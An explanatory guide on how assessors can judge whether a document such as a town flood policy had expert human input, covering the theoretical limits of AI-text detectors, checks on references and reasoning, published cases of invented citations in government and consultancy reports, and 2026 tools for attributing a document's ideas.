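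The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram don't list Kazakh among their supported languages. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the AI text in a benchmark of other languages, about twice as much as its small open version. According to Las Vergnas, Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. So if the engineer writes her policy in Dutch and has a model translate it, the assessor shouldn't rely on Pangram's label.

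### The limit on any detector

Better training has fixed many of these failures, but how far detectors can improve depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Suppose a flood policy could open with one of only four sentences, and an ideal detector is given the exact rates at which people and models use each.

| Opening sentence | Probability if a person writes it | Probability if a model writes it |
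|---|---|---|
| "We close Mill Lane at 1.2 metres." | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Mill Lane closes when the river reaches 1.2 metres." | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Closure of Mill Lane will commence at 1.2 metres." | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "This policy ensures the timely closure of Mill Lane." | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The total variation distance, TV, measures how different the two columns are. It is half the sum of the differences between them, ignoring signs:

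TV = ½ × (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.35) = 0.5

For real documents, the sum runs over every possible text. TV is 0 if people and models are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The ideal detector attributes each sentence to whichever source uses it more, so it flags the last two. It wrongly flags 20% of human openings (0.15 + 0.05) and misses 30% of AI ones (0.10 + 0.20), an average error of 25%. Schnell shows that, if human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can achieve is

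best average error = ½(1 − TV)

With TV = 0.5 this gives 0.25, as in the example. No algorithm can do better, because people sometimes write "This policy ensures the timely closure of Mill Lane", and nothing in the sentence shows that a person wrote it this time.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a related limit that holds at every threshold. A detector's detection rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV, since TV is the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text from any one set. With TV = 0.5, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of AI ones. Catching more than 90% at that false-positive rate would require a TV above 0.89.

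The same condition limits the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one (0.5 is guessing). Sadasivan and colleagues plot the highest detection rate that TV allows against each false-positive rate, and the area under that line gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Depending on how the texts differ, even an ideal detector may not reach it. In the four-sentence example, the ideal detector has an AUROC of about 0.81.

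To conclude from the formula that detection is hopeless, Sadasivan and colleagues also have to assume that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people. They support this assumption with small artificial languages and with estimates for GPT-2 models, whose output got closer to human text as the models got larger. They acknowledge that nobody can measure TV precisely for real writing, because there are far too many possible texts.

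Later results count against that assumption so far. The limit implies that TV is at least as large as any detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. In the late-2026 comparison, Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of AI texts and flagged almost no human ones, so TV for those texts was at least about 0.97. One likely reason for the high TV is that developers have mostly trained chatbots to be helpful, not to be indistinguishable from people. A developer who trained a model purely to imitate human writing could still make TV much smaller.

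The same calculation shows that several of the failures above were failures of particular detectors and not of detection in general.

| Text | Caught by a detector not built for it | Caught by a detector built for it | Smallest TV consistent with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer's abstracts | 3.8% | 97.4%, with 1% false positives | 0.96 |
| Proofs by leading models, as extracted text | 32.4% | 87.7%, with 0.1% false positives | 0.88 |
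| Kazakh passages | At most 1.3% | 85.2%, with 0.9% false positives | 0.84 |

These values apply to the collections the researchers tested, and may partly reflect accidental differences such as the shorter AI passages in Kazakh. They suggest that the texts contained plenty of evidence even when the first detector missed it.

With polishing, though, the overlap can be real. As a model changes fewer of the engineer's words, its polished policies become more like the ones she writes alone, and TV falls towards 0. If the model changes nothing, TV is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing. Nor can a detector tell whether an expert checked a model's draft if the expert found nothing to correct.

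### Why longer texts are easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that Sadasivan and colleagues were too pessimistic because small differences between human and AI text add up. An assessor may learn very little from one sentence, but after reading a hundred can notice that slightly too many sound like a model.

In the example, suppose the assessor sees two sentences that the same source chose independently, with the same probabilities each time. TV over the 16 possible pairs is 0.64, and the best average error falls from 25% to 18%. With 20 such sentences, TV is at least 0.98 and the best average error is below 1%. The error falls because the assessor has more evidence, with no change in how people or models write.

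Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV for a collection of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, unless TV for a single sample is 0. If TV for a single sample is 0.1, the AUROC for one sample can't exceed about 0.6, which is hardly better than guessing. With enough samples, the AUROC can get arbitrarily close to 1. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so if a new model halves the difference from human writing, the assessor needs about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

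Both results hold because they describe different amounts of evidence. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to whatever text the detector receives, so for a long document it depends on the TV of the whole document, which can be much larger than that of a sentence. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same bound with this larger value. The remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns whether models will become so similar to people that no realistic amount of text is enough to tell them apart.

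But assessors seldom have ideal samples. Sentences in one policy are not independent, because they share a subject, a format and often whole phrases. If the policy repeats "the duty officer will close the road" in twelve sections, the later repetitions add almost no evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related sentences and find that detection remains possible but takes more text, and a two-page notice may never contain enough.

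Their argument also assumes that every sample comes from the same source. That might be true of their example, an automated social media account with thousands of posts, but not of a policy in which the engineer wrote the underpass chapter and a model wrote the introduction. Adding the introduction to the evidence doesn't help the assessor work out who wrote the chapter, and could mislead them. Similarly, pooling twenty of the clerk's reports might prove that a model wrote some of them, but it wouldn't show which ones he wrote himself.

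### Human writing varies

Schnell points out that the formulas wrongly treat human writing as one source with fixed probabilities. A child in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently, and their writing changes over time. AI text also varies with the model's version, its instructions and any later editing. A general-purpose detector has to separate every kind of human writing from every kind of AI writing, so it may perform far worse on some kinds than it does on average.

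Liang and colleagues' results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' because Liang and colleagues tested 2023 detectors on people whose prose was close to what those detectors classified as AI-generated, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on the same kind of essay they later tested. Similarly, a Czech replication that Ozaman cites found no systematic bias against non-native writers. A finding that a detector is fair or unfair applies to the writers and detectors tested.

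An average false-positive rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for a minority of writers. A rate of 1% could mean that every writer runs a 1% risk, or that five writers in 100 have a fifth of their documents wrongly flagged and the other 95 run no risk. If the town's engineer is one of those five, the detector will keep flagging her work, and testing more of her documents will make the case against her look stronger when it isn't.

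The best protection is to test the detector on human-written documents like the one in question. The council could run it on policies from before ChatGPT, including the engineer's own. If it flags none of 300 such policies, the false-positive rate for that kind of document is probably below about 1%. If it flags several of the engineer's old policies, the assessor should disregard its label on her new one.

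## Checking the references, facts and reasoning

A detector's label describes only a document's wording, so the council can't use it to find out whether the closing levels in its flood policy are right. An assessor has to check the content. References are a good place to start, because much of the checking requires no knowledge of the subject. For each one, the assessor should find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether a specialist would have chosen it.

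### Whether the source exists

The quickest check is to search for the exact title, then open the journal's contents page for the cited year and volume. Many articles also have a DOI, a permanent code that should lead to the same article. Recognising the authors' names isn't enough. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier research in which invented references often combined real authors with titles that don't exist.

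A dead link proves little by itself, because web pages move. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looks up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, and the paper counts an address as invented if the archive has no copy from any date. An assessor can do the same by hand, but the archive is incomplete, so a missing copy is not quite proof that the address was invented.

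Some real sources aren't online. If the flood policy cites a 2017 survey of the town's culverts and no search finds it, the assessor should ask for a copy before calling it invented, since the engineer may have one in a filing cabinet. If she does, the reference is unusually good evidence that somebody with local knowledge worked on the policy, because a model would not have produced it without input from someone who knew about the survey.

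If a document has too many references to check, the assessor can check a random sample. Suppose that 6 of 60 references are invented and the assessor checks 15. The chance that the first one checked is real is 54 in 60. If it is, the chance that the next is real is 53 in 59, and so on up to the fifteenth:

chance of missing all six = 54/60 × 53/59 × … × 40/46 ≈ 0.16

The assessor will therefore find at least one invented reference about 84% of the time. The chance is much lower if the document contains fewer invented references.

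| Invented references among 60 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 15 | Chance by checking 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 88% |
| 6 | 84% | 99% |

A clean sample can also hide a serious problem. Even if nine of the 60 references were invented, a sample of 15 would miss them all about 6% of the time. These figures hold only if the assessor picks the references at random rather than, say, taking the first 15 on the list. The assessor should also check every reference behind an important claim, such as a closing level. Finding one invented reference is a good reason to check all the others.

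### Whether it supports the claim, and whether a specialist would have chosen it

The assessor should then open the source, find the passage that is supposed to support the claim, and compare its numbers, its units, and the people, places or things studied with those in the claim. For example, the policy might state that cars start to float in 30 centimetres of water and cite a real study that tested only lorries. The study is on the right topic, but it doesn't support the claim. If the passage is hard to find, the assessor can ask the author for a page number, which somebody who has read the source should be able to supply.

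It is harder to judge whether a specialist would have chosen the source. A drainage engineer would probably rely on current national guidance, the gauge's own records and the report on the town's last flood. Someone who doesn't know the subject might cite a press release, a pump manufacturer's website or a standard that has been replaced. An assessor who isn't a specialist can show a specialist the reference list and ask what is odd or missing. Specialists will disagree about some choices, and a model can find the usual guidance too, so a bad choice of sources is more informative than a good one.

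### Facts without a reference

Many important claims in a policy have no reference. The assessor can often check them by asking the people they concern, looking at the original records or visiting the place.

Checking facts against each other also helps. Suppose the policy states that Station Road floods when the river reaches 1.5 metres, and that the council will close the road when the bridge gauge reads 1.4. Elsewhere it states that the gauge lags the river by forty minutes and the river can rise 30 centimetres an hour. The river can therefore rise 20 centimetres in forty minutes, so when the gauge reads 1.4 metres, the river may already be at 1.6 and the road under water. All four facts could be correct, but anyone who had thought about them together would have chosen a lower closing level.

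### Government and consultancy cases

Several governments and large firms have published documents that would have failed these checks. On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy. The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of the draft's academic sources were fictitious. ITWeb (2026) puts the number at up to six, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at 10% or more of the academic references. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he admitted that nobody had verified the citations properly and said "the most plausible explanation" was that AI had generated them. The department suspended two officials while it investigated.

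*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, describes the trouble the consultancy Deloitte had with two government reports in 2025. The Australian government paid about $290,000 for one of them, a 237-page report on its welfare system. A researcher noticed that it cited academic papers that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. Deloitte had to refund part of its fee but maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

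The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million for Deloitte's 526-page report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited invented papers, some attributed to real researchers. One was Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, who had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report, and that staff had used it "selectively" to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct the citations and stood by the recommendations. But *The Independent* found that the report had used some of the invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Those conclusions need new evidence, though correcting the citations might be enough for points that Deloitte had established in other ways.

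KPMG, another consultancy, published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents. GPTZero, an AI detection company, checked its 45 citations and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. GPTZero profits from concern about AI errors, but other evidence confirms that the report was unreliable. Four organisations described in it, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had got their use of AI wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The report said that UBS used AI agents throughout its investment advice, risk management and compliance work, which UBS called "factually incorrect", according to Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*. A phone call to UBS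 before publication would probably have caught the mistake. KPMG took the report down and began its own investigation. Its spokesperson said that it expects staff to follow its guidelines on responsible AI use, which is not an admission that AI caused the errors.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding rules for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for organisations that were suing HHS, looked up the seven articles cited in the funding notices and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

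Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes some of the real articles HHS cited. One was about infection rates among adults with several partners, but HHS cited it for a claim about teenagers' sexual decisions. Another reviewed methods of family planning, and HHS cited it to show that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Correcting the journal names would not have made these references support HHS's claims.

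On 19 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) called citations like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The case was at an early stage, and the judge inferred this from the kind of error without citing any admission by HHS. He also found other problems with the rules, including vague terms and missing explanations, and temporarily blocked the rules. HealthDay (2026) noted that this was not the first federal health policy with suspected AI-generated citations.

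### What an invented reference shows

An invented reference shows that nobody competent checked the published version of that passage, because anyone who tried to read the source would have found that it doesn't exist. If most of a document's references are invented, as GPTZero found in KPMG's report, nobody competent can have checked much of the document.

An invented reference does not show that a model wrote the whole document, or that no expert contributed elsewhere. Suppose the engineer writes the underpass chapter from her own measurements, and the clerk asks a chatbot for references for the introduction. If two of those are invented, the closing levels are still as sound as before. The engineer might also ask a chatbot for a source for something she has known for years, and get an invented reference for a correct claim. The assessor should therefore recheck the claims in the affected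 passages and look harder at the rest, but not reject the whole policy on this evidence alone.

An invented reference does not prove that anyone used AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that don't exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain how they got there, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the citations had come from. Axis Intelligence's public tracker of AI failures listed the case, although its rules exclude cases in which a court has not established the origin of false citations.

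The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI was absent, either. Greg Lake, another lawyer before the same court, had filed a brief full of fictitious cases in a divorce appeal. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reported that the court's March 2026 opinion called the brief only "potentially AI-generated". Lake first told the judges that he had uploaded the wrong version while travelling, but later admitted using AI, according to a summary on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. In both cases, the court could act on the false citations without knowing whether AI had produced them. An assessor can likewise record "reference 14 does not exist" without deciding where it came from.

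### How often models invent references

Early chatbots wrote references from memory and often got them wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reviews a study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented. Invented references were more common on obscure subjects. In another study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. A policy on a small town's drainage would therefore be more likely to contain invented references than a report on climate change.

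Some later models still produced many invalid citations. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models produced invalid citations at rates from 14% to 95%, and that letting models search online made no consistent difference. One possible reason, given in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), is that a model connected to a database can still corrupt an author's name or a DOI while processing the search results.

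Rao and colleagues checked web addresses instead of full bibliographic references and found much lower rates. They tested ten systems from 2024 and 2025, all with web search, and between 3% and 13% of the addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with web search. But the study included only two such agents. Google's rate was 13.3%, while OpenAI's was 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary models.

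*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figures for 2026 models. The researchers, from the consultancy PwC, gave 14 models research questions and web search, then tested the citations in the resulting reports. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of the links worked. So at most about 6% of a model's links could have been invented, and probably fewer, since paywalls and pages that had moved also counted as failures. Between 81% and 96% of the citations led to a page on the right topic.

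Far fewer of the sources supported the claims. Another model compared each claim with the page cited for it, and the researchers reviewed some of its judgments by hand.

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
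| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read.

These figures may be somewhat harsh. The researchers applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the source may not have been meant to support. They also counted a claim as unsupported if the judging model's verdict was uncertain. Models released since then may do better. Still, the results suggest that assessors should now spend less time looking for made-up sources and more time reading the real ones to check that they support the claims.

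### Why clean references are weak evidence

If every reference in a document existed, that used to suggest a careful person had compiled the list, but software can now do much of that work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether links work and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine, and let the models correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The town's clerk could use such a tool without knowing anything about drainage.

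An invented reference is stronger evidence that no expert checked a document than a clean reference list is that one did. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 98% of policies an engineer has checked contain no invented references, compared with 80% of policies a model wrote and nobody checked. A checked policy is then only about 1.2 times as likely as an unchecked one to have a clean list (98 ÷ 80), but an unchecked policy is ten times as likely as a checked one to contain an invented reference (20 ÷ 2).

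References that support their claims are somewhat better evidence of expert input than references that merely exist, since models get this wrong more often than they invent sources. But a clerk can read a source and compare a number as well as an engineer can, so this kind of checking shows diligence rather than knowledge of the subject.

### Testing the reasoning

A document can have perfect references and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Suppose one draft of the flood policy contains this clause, which relies on the gauge:

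> The Council will close the underpass in a timely manner when the bridge gauge indicates a significant risk of flooding. The gauge was installed in 2016 and is accurate to one centimetre. The Council will work with partners to minimise disruption.

Another draft relies on the weather forecast:

> The duty officer closes the underpass when the forecast exceeds 20 mm of rain in three hours. We do not wait for the bridge gauge, because it lags the river by forty minutes and the underpass fills in twenty-five. We expect about nine closures a year, five of them unnecessary. A pump would prevent most of these but costs £400,000, more than the year's drainage budget. The county owns the road, so the officer acts under the 2021 agreement in Appendix C.

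The assessor can test whether a detail supports the conclusion by deleting it and seeing whether the argument suffers. The gauge clause gives the same instruction without the gauge's installation date and accuracy, but the forecast clause needs the figures of forty and twenty-five minutes to explain why the gauge should be ignored. A model could pass this test if the clerk told it to give a reason for every number and cut the numbers that had none. It could also invent the forty minutes, so the assessor should compare the gauge's log with the recorded times of past floods.

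The assessor should also look for rejected options and drawbacks, because most real decisions make something worse. The forecast clause lists five unnecessary closures a year as a drawback and explains why the town won't buy a pump. The gauge clause mentions no alternative and no drawback beyond "disruption". In the HHS case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia criticised a similar gap. HHS had previously funded many other new approaches to preventing teenage pregnancy, but did not explain why it was abandoning them and requiring body literacy in every experimental project. A model asked for three rejected options will supply them, with prices, even if nobody at the council considered them, so the assessor could ask to see the pump supplier's quotation.

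A term should mean the same thing in every section. If "closed" means a locked barrier in chapter 2 and a warning sign in chapter 5, drivers may drive into the water. The assessor can list the important terms and search for every use of each. The gauge clause depends on "significant risk", so the policy needs to define that term. The court found that HHS had not defined "DEI", "gender ideology" or the "normalization" of sexual activity, although an organisation could lose its grant for breaking the rules on them. Hennepin County lost a grant partly over "normalization" and could only guess what it had done wrong. Consistency is probably the easiest test for a model to pass, since the clerk can ask it to find and correct every inconsistent term in the whole policy. A policy that fails probably had no careful final check by a person or an AI.

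Finally, the provisions have to fit local law, budgets and institutions. Somebody must have the legal power to close the road, the money to pay for barriers, and staff on duty at three in the morning. The forecast clause covers the road's ownership and the budget but not night staffing, and the gauge clause leaves out who should act. HHS's rules seem to have had a serious problem of this kind. By law, most of the programme must repeat projects proven to work, yet HHS itself noted a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. The judge thought the body literacy requirement seemed irreconcilable with the law but left that question for later.

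A model could pass this test too if it had the relevant law, the council's budget and the agreement with the county. It is more likely to miss arrangements that nobody has written down. For example, the engineer would know if the only key to the barriers was kept at a depot that closes at six.

A document that fails these tests may still have had expert input. American courts can strike down an agency's decision if it is too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion or the agency's expertise, but an agency can employ many specialists and still issue a poorly reasoned rule because its leaders overruled them or never consulted them. Similarly, the engineer may have written the forecast clause, and a committee may have replaced it with the gauge clause because councillors disliked closing roads on dry days.

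Passing doesn't prove that an expert was involved, either. The clerk could paste all four tests into a chatbot and get a clause very like the forecast clause, with every figure invented. To rule out invented figures, the assessor would have to check them against the gauge log, the rainfall records, the pump quotation and the county agreement. If they are all correct, the clause has a sound factual basis, but the clerk may have given the model the same four files.

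## Testing whose ideas the document contains

Even if every figure in the forecast clause matches the town's records, the assessor doesn't know whose idea the clause was. In 2026, several research groups published methods for estimating who supplied a document's ideas. The methods are designed to assess the document's claims and ignore its wording.

### Judging an outline instead of the text

Hardly any documents come with a reliable record of who had the ideas, which makes it difficult to train a detector of AI ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues found a way round this when they built IdeaLens, the detector that flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's column. They trained it on labels for the wording, which are cheap to get, but removed the wording from the documents:

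1. They collected about a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled either human or AI. They left out mixed documents and assumed that the words and ideas of the rest usually came from the same source.
2. A model reduced each document to an outline. Every item in the outline has a role, such as "evidence" or "recommendation", and a short description of what the author said at that point.
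3. A model then paraphrased each outline without access to the document, to remove phrases that the outline had copied.
4. They trained a network to predict Pangram's label for the document from the paraphrased outline alone.

Very little human style survived these steps. Pangram labelled only 0.3% of the text in the paraphrased outlines of human documents as human. IdeaLens could still tell these outlines from those of AI documents, so it must have been using the content.

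An outline of the forecast clause might include "Instruction: close the underpass when the forecast exceeds 20 mm of rain in three hours" and "Explanation: the gauge responds too late". The engineer's blunt notes and a model's polished version of them would produce nearly the same outline, so they should get the same verdict.

Rajendhran and colleagues took 237 human-written documents and had models write new ones from six prompts, each containing more of the original author's plan than the last. For a blog post about a restaurant, the shortest prompt was just a request for a review of a restaurant visit. The longest included every item in the outline and an instruction to add nothing.

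| What the prompt contained | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| Genre, audience and tone as well | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| Main themes as well | 86.1% | 100.0% |
| Order of the items' roles as well | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Themes and full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with nothing to be added | 6.8% | 92.4% |

When the original document was AI-written, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain its results. The flagging rate in the table fell most when the prompts began to include what each item said as well as its role. An engineer who tells a model to "explain the problem, give the evidence, then make a recommendation" has therefore supplied very little that IdeaLens would classify as her ideas.

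IdeaLens also did well on human writing that a model had reworked. Across twelve collections of human ideas in AI wording, it labelled an average of 94.7% of the documents human, compared with 43.8% for Pangram. It flagged 8.2% of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite, while Pangram 4 flagged 96.4%. Translation made little difference, because the outline is always in English. IdeaLens would probably label the engineer's Dutch policy and its English translation the same way, although Dutch was not among the 24 languages the researchers tested.

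### AI ideas in a person's words

The opposite case, in which the clerk asks a model what a policy should contain and writes it up himself, is much harder to study. Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write 50 short stories and reduced them to outlines. Seventeen computer science students and academics then wrote new stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 48 of the model's original stories and 34 of the 50 new ones. Pangram flagged four of the new ones.

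The test used only 50 stories, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 79%. In most of the stories that IdeaLens missed, the writer had added events or details of an imaginary world. The writers were told to follow the plan closely, and they kept about 94% of it. A clerk could drop, reorder and add points, which might make AI ideas harder to detect. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with policies or reports.

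IdeaLens also detects the newest models' writing less reliably. It caught 97.0% of stories by the five older models in one collection, but only 78.5% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% by GPT-6 Astra and 51.0% by Claude Opus 5. A "human ideas" label on a recent document is therefore weak evidence that a person supplied its ideas.

The verdict can also change from one run to the next, because a model writes a new outline each time. Rajendhran and colleagues ran 400 documents five times each. The verdict was the same every time for 94% of the documents chosen at random, but for only 52.5% of those whose scores were close to the threshold. A run costs about six cents, so an assessor can afford several, and should treat the result as inconclusive if the verdict changes.

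### How human and AI ideas differ

Rajendhran and colleagues had a model compare the outline items that IdeaLens scored as most human with those it scored as most AI-like. They grouped the differences into four contrasts.

| Contrast | Human idea | AI idea |
|---|---|---|
| Details that matter to the point, or that would fit any similar subject | A camera's hatch for the battery and memory card can't be opened on a tripod. | A speaker has "premium audio fidelity" and low power consumption. |
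| Specifics a reader can use, or that only look specific | A shop made 700 yuan in ten days, more than twice the highest likely cost of the prizes. | Software teams should handle obstacles with "risk reduction strategies" and "Agile methodologies". |
| Claims with limits, or claims that go beyond the evidence | A new fleet should enter passenger service in mid-2022, starting from Montreal. | A newly released car will leave a permanent legacy. |
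| Costs that the author keeps in, or that disappear | A dog owner will aim only for a first-level certificate, because the nearest training centre is 250 miles away. | A laptop strikes an "ideal equilibrium" of power, battery life, build and software. |

An assessor can look for the same contrasts without software. For example, the promise in the gauge clause to "work with partners to minimise disruption" would fit almost any council policy.

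A single item is weak evidence. The researchers estimated how often IdeaLens scored an item with a certain feature as more human than one without it, so 50% would mean no connection. The figure was 67% for items that named a source the reader could find and 27% for items that promised every benefit at once. These differences are modest, and IdeaLens gets its accuracy by combining many items from the same document.

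The contrasts also describe human ideas in general, good or bad. Details that serve no purpose leaned human too, at 66%. The gauge's installation date in the gauge clause is one such detail. It may be a slight sign that a person chose the clause's contents, but it is no sign that the person understood drainage. As with the tests of reasoning, a clerk who has read the list could also ask a model to satisfy it.

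### Asking a general model who had the ideas

In the same prompt they used to test general models on wording, Desai and colleagues also asked separately what share of the ideas came from AI. On their full collection, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon judged the source of the ideas correctly 89% to 90% of the time, compared with 87% for IdeaLens. But accuracy differed greatly between the combinations of human and AI words and ideas. The table shows accuracy on ideas in the smaller sample of 860 documents.

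| Detector | Human ideas, human words | Human ideas, AI words | AI ideas, AI words | AI ideas, human words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 89.2% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100.0% | 96.6% | 91.3% | 72.0% |
| IdeaLens | 100.0% | 93.4% | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 98.0% | 93.7% | 62.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 89.5% | 85.4% | 40.0% |
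| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.6% | 98.0% | 90.6% | 30.0% |

The leading models rarely attributed a person's ideas to AI. Among the 9,687 English documents known to be written by people, Gemini 4 Carbon made this mistake in none and IdeaLens in 0.21%. If the engineer dictates her policy to a model, a leading model that later assesses the document will probably attribute the ideas to a person.

The models more often made the opposite mistake, crediting a person with the ideas in a document that was entirely AI-generated. Even Fable 5.2 did this for about one in ten such documents. The last column covers the same 50 short stories as before, so each story is worth two percentage points. Fable 5.2 got 49 of them right and Gemini 4 Argon only 15, though the two did about equally well on everything else. The choice of model for this test therefore matters to an assessor who suspects that the clerk rewrote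 an AI-generated policy, although Fable's impressive result was for fiction.

How an assessor asks the question also affects the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored more than ten percentage points higher on human ideas in AI wording when prompted to list its observations before giving a verdict. The models tended to cite openly stated themes and morals as signs of AI ideas, and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of human ideas.

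Some weaker models also relied on dates. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned years and changed every year to 2026. The three leading models they tested each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on whether the ideas came from a human or an AI, no more than when given the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30, all but one from human to AI. If the flood policy discusses the floods of 2019, rerunning the test with the years changed is worthwhile.

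### Measuring what a model would not have written

IdeaLens and the general models judge whether ideas look like AI ideas in general. An assessor may be more interested in whether a model could have come up with these particular ideas without help. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, proposed a way to measure this, which they named after a baseball statistic that compares a player with the replacement any team could easily get. In their method the replacement is a baseline draft. The method needs no training and works as follows:

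1. A model writes a baseline draft from the task description, which for a news article is the headline.
2. The model lists the facts in the submitted document and the same number of facts from the baseline draft. It enters each fact in a form with fields for subject, action, object, quantity, date and quotation, which removes much of the original style.
3. The model writes a new document from each list of facts.
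4. The method calculates the average surprisal of both new documents for a model that has only the task description. It repeats the extraction and rewriting several times to get a set of scores for each document.
5. If a statistical test shows that the submitted document's versions are more surprising than the baseline's, the method removes facts one at a time from both lists and tests again after each tenth of the facts has gone.
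6. It stops when the test no longer finds a difference.

The score depends on how many facts are left at that point:

score = 1 − (facts left ÷ facts at the start)

Suppose the flood policy contains 20 facts, and its rebuilt versions remain more surprising than the baseline's until 14 facts are removed. With 6 left, the score is 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. A policy that never differed from the baseline would score 0.

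Step 4 always measures the surprisal of text the model itself has just written, so a person's unusual phrasing should have little effect. In the more thorough version of the method, the model tries leaving out each remaining fact in turn and drops the one whose absence makes the text most predictable. The facts it drops early are therefore the ones it would have been least likely to supply.

One of the articles was headlined "Venezuela detains six military, police officials: family members, activists". The facts that remained at the end included the arrest of six members of the military and police, and President Maduro's denial that he held political prisoners. A model could guess both from the headline or general knowledge. The dropped facts were ones somebody had to find out, including the arrest of a named man in a parking lot in Guatire, the detention of another in nearby Guarenas, and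 a daughter's demand to know where her father was. The article scored 0.7.

The 100 human-written news articles that Sharma and colleagues tested also had a median score of 0.7, while articles that a model wrote from the same headlines had a median of 0.0. Neither having a model rewrite a human article from a bullet-point summary nor translating the article into German or Korean and back changed the score much.

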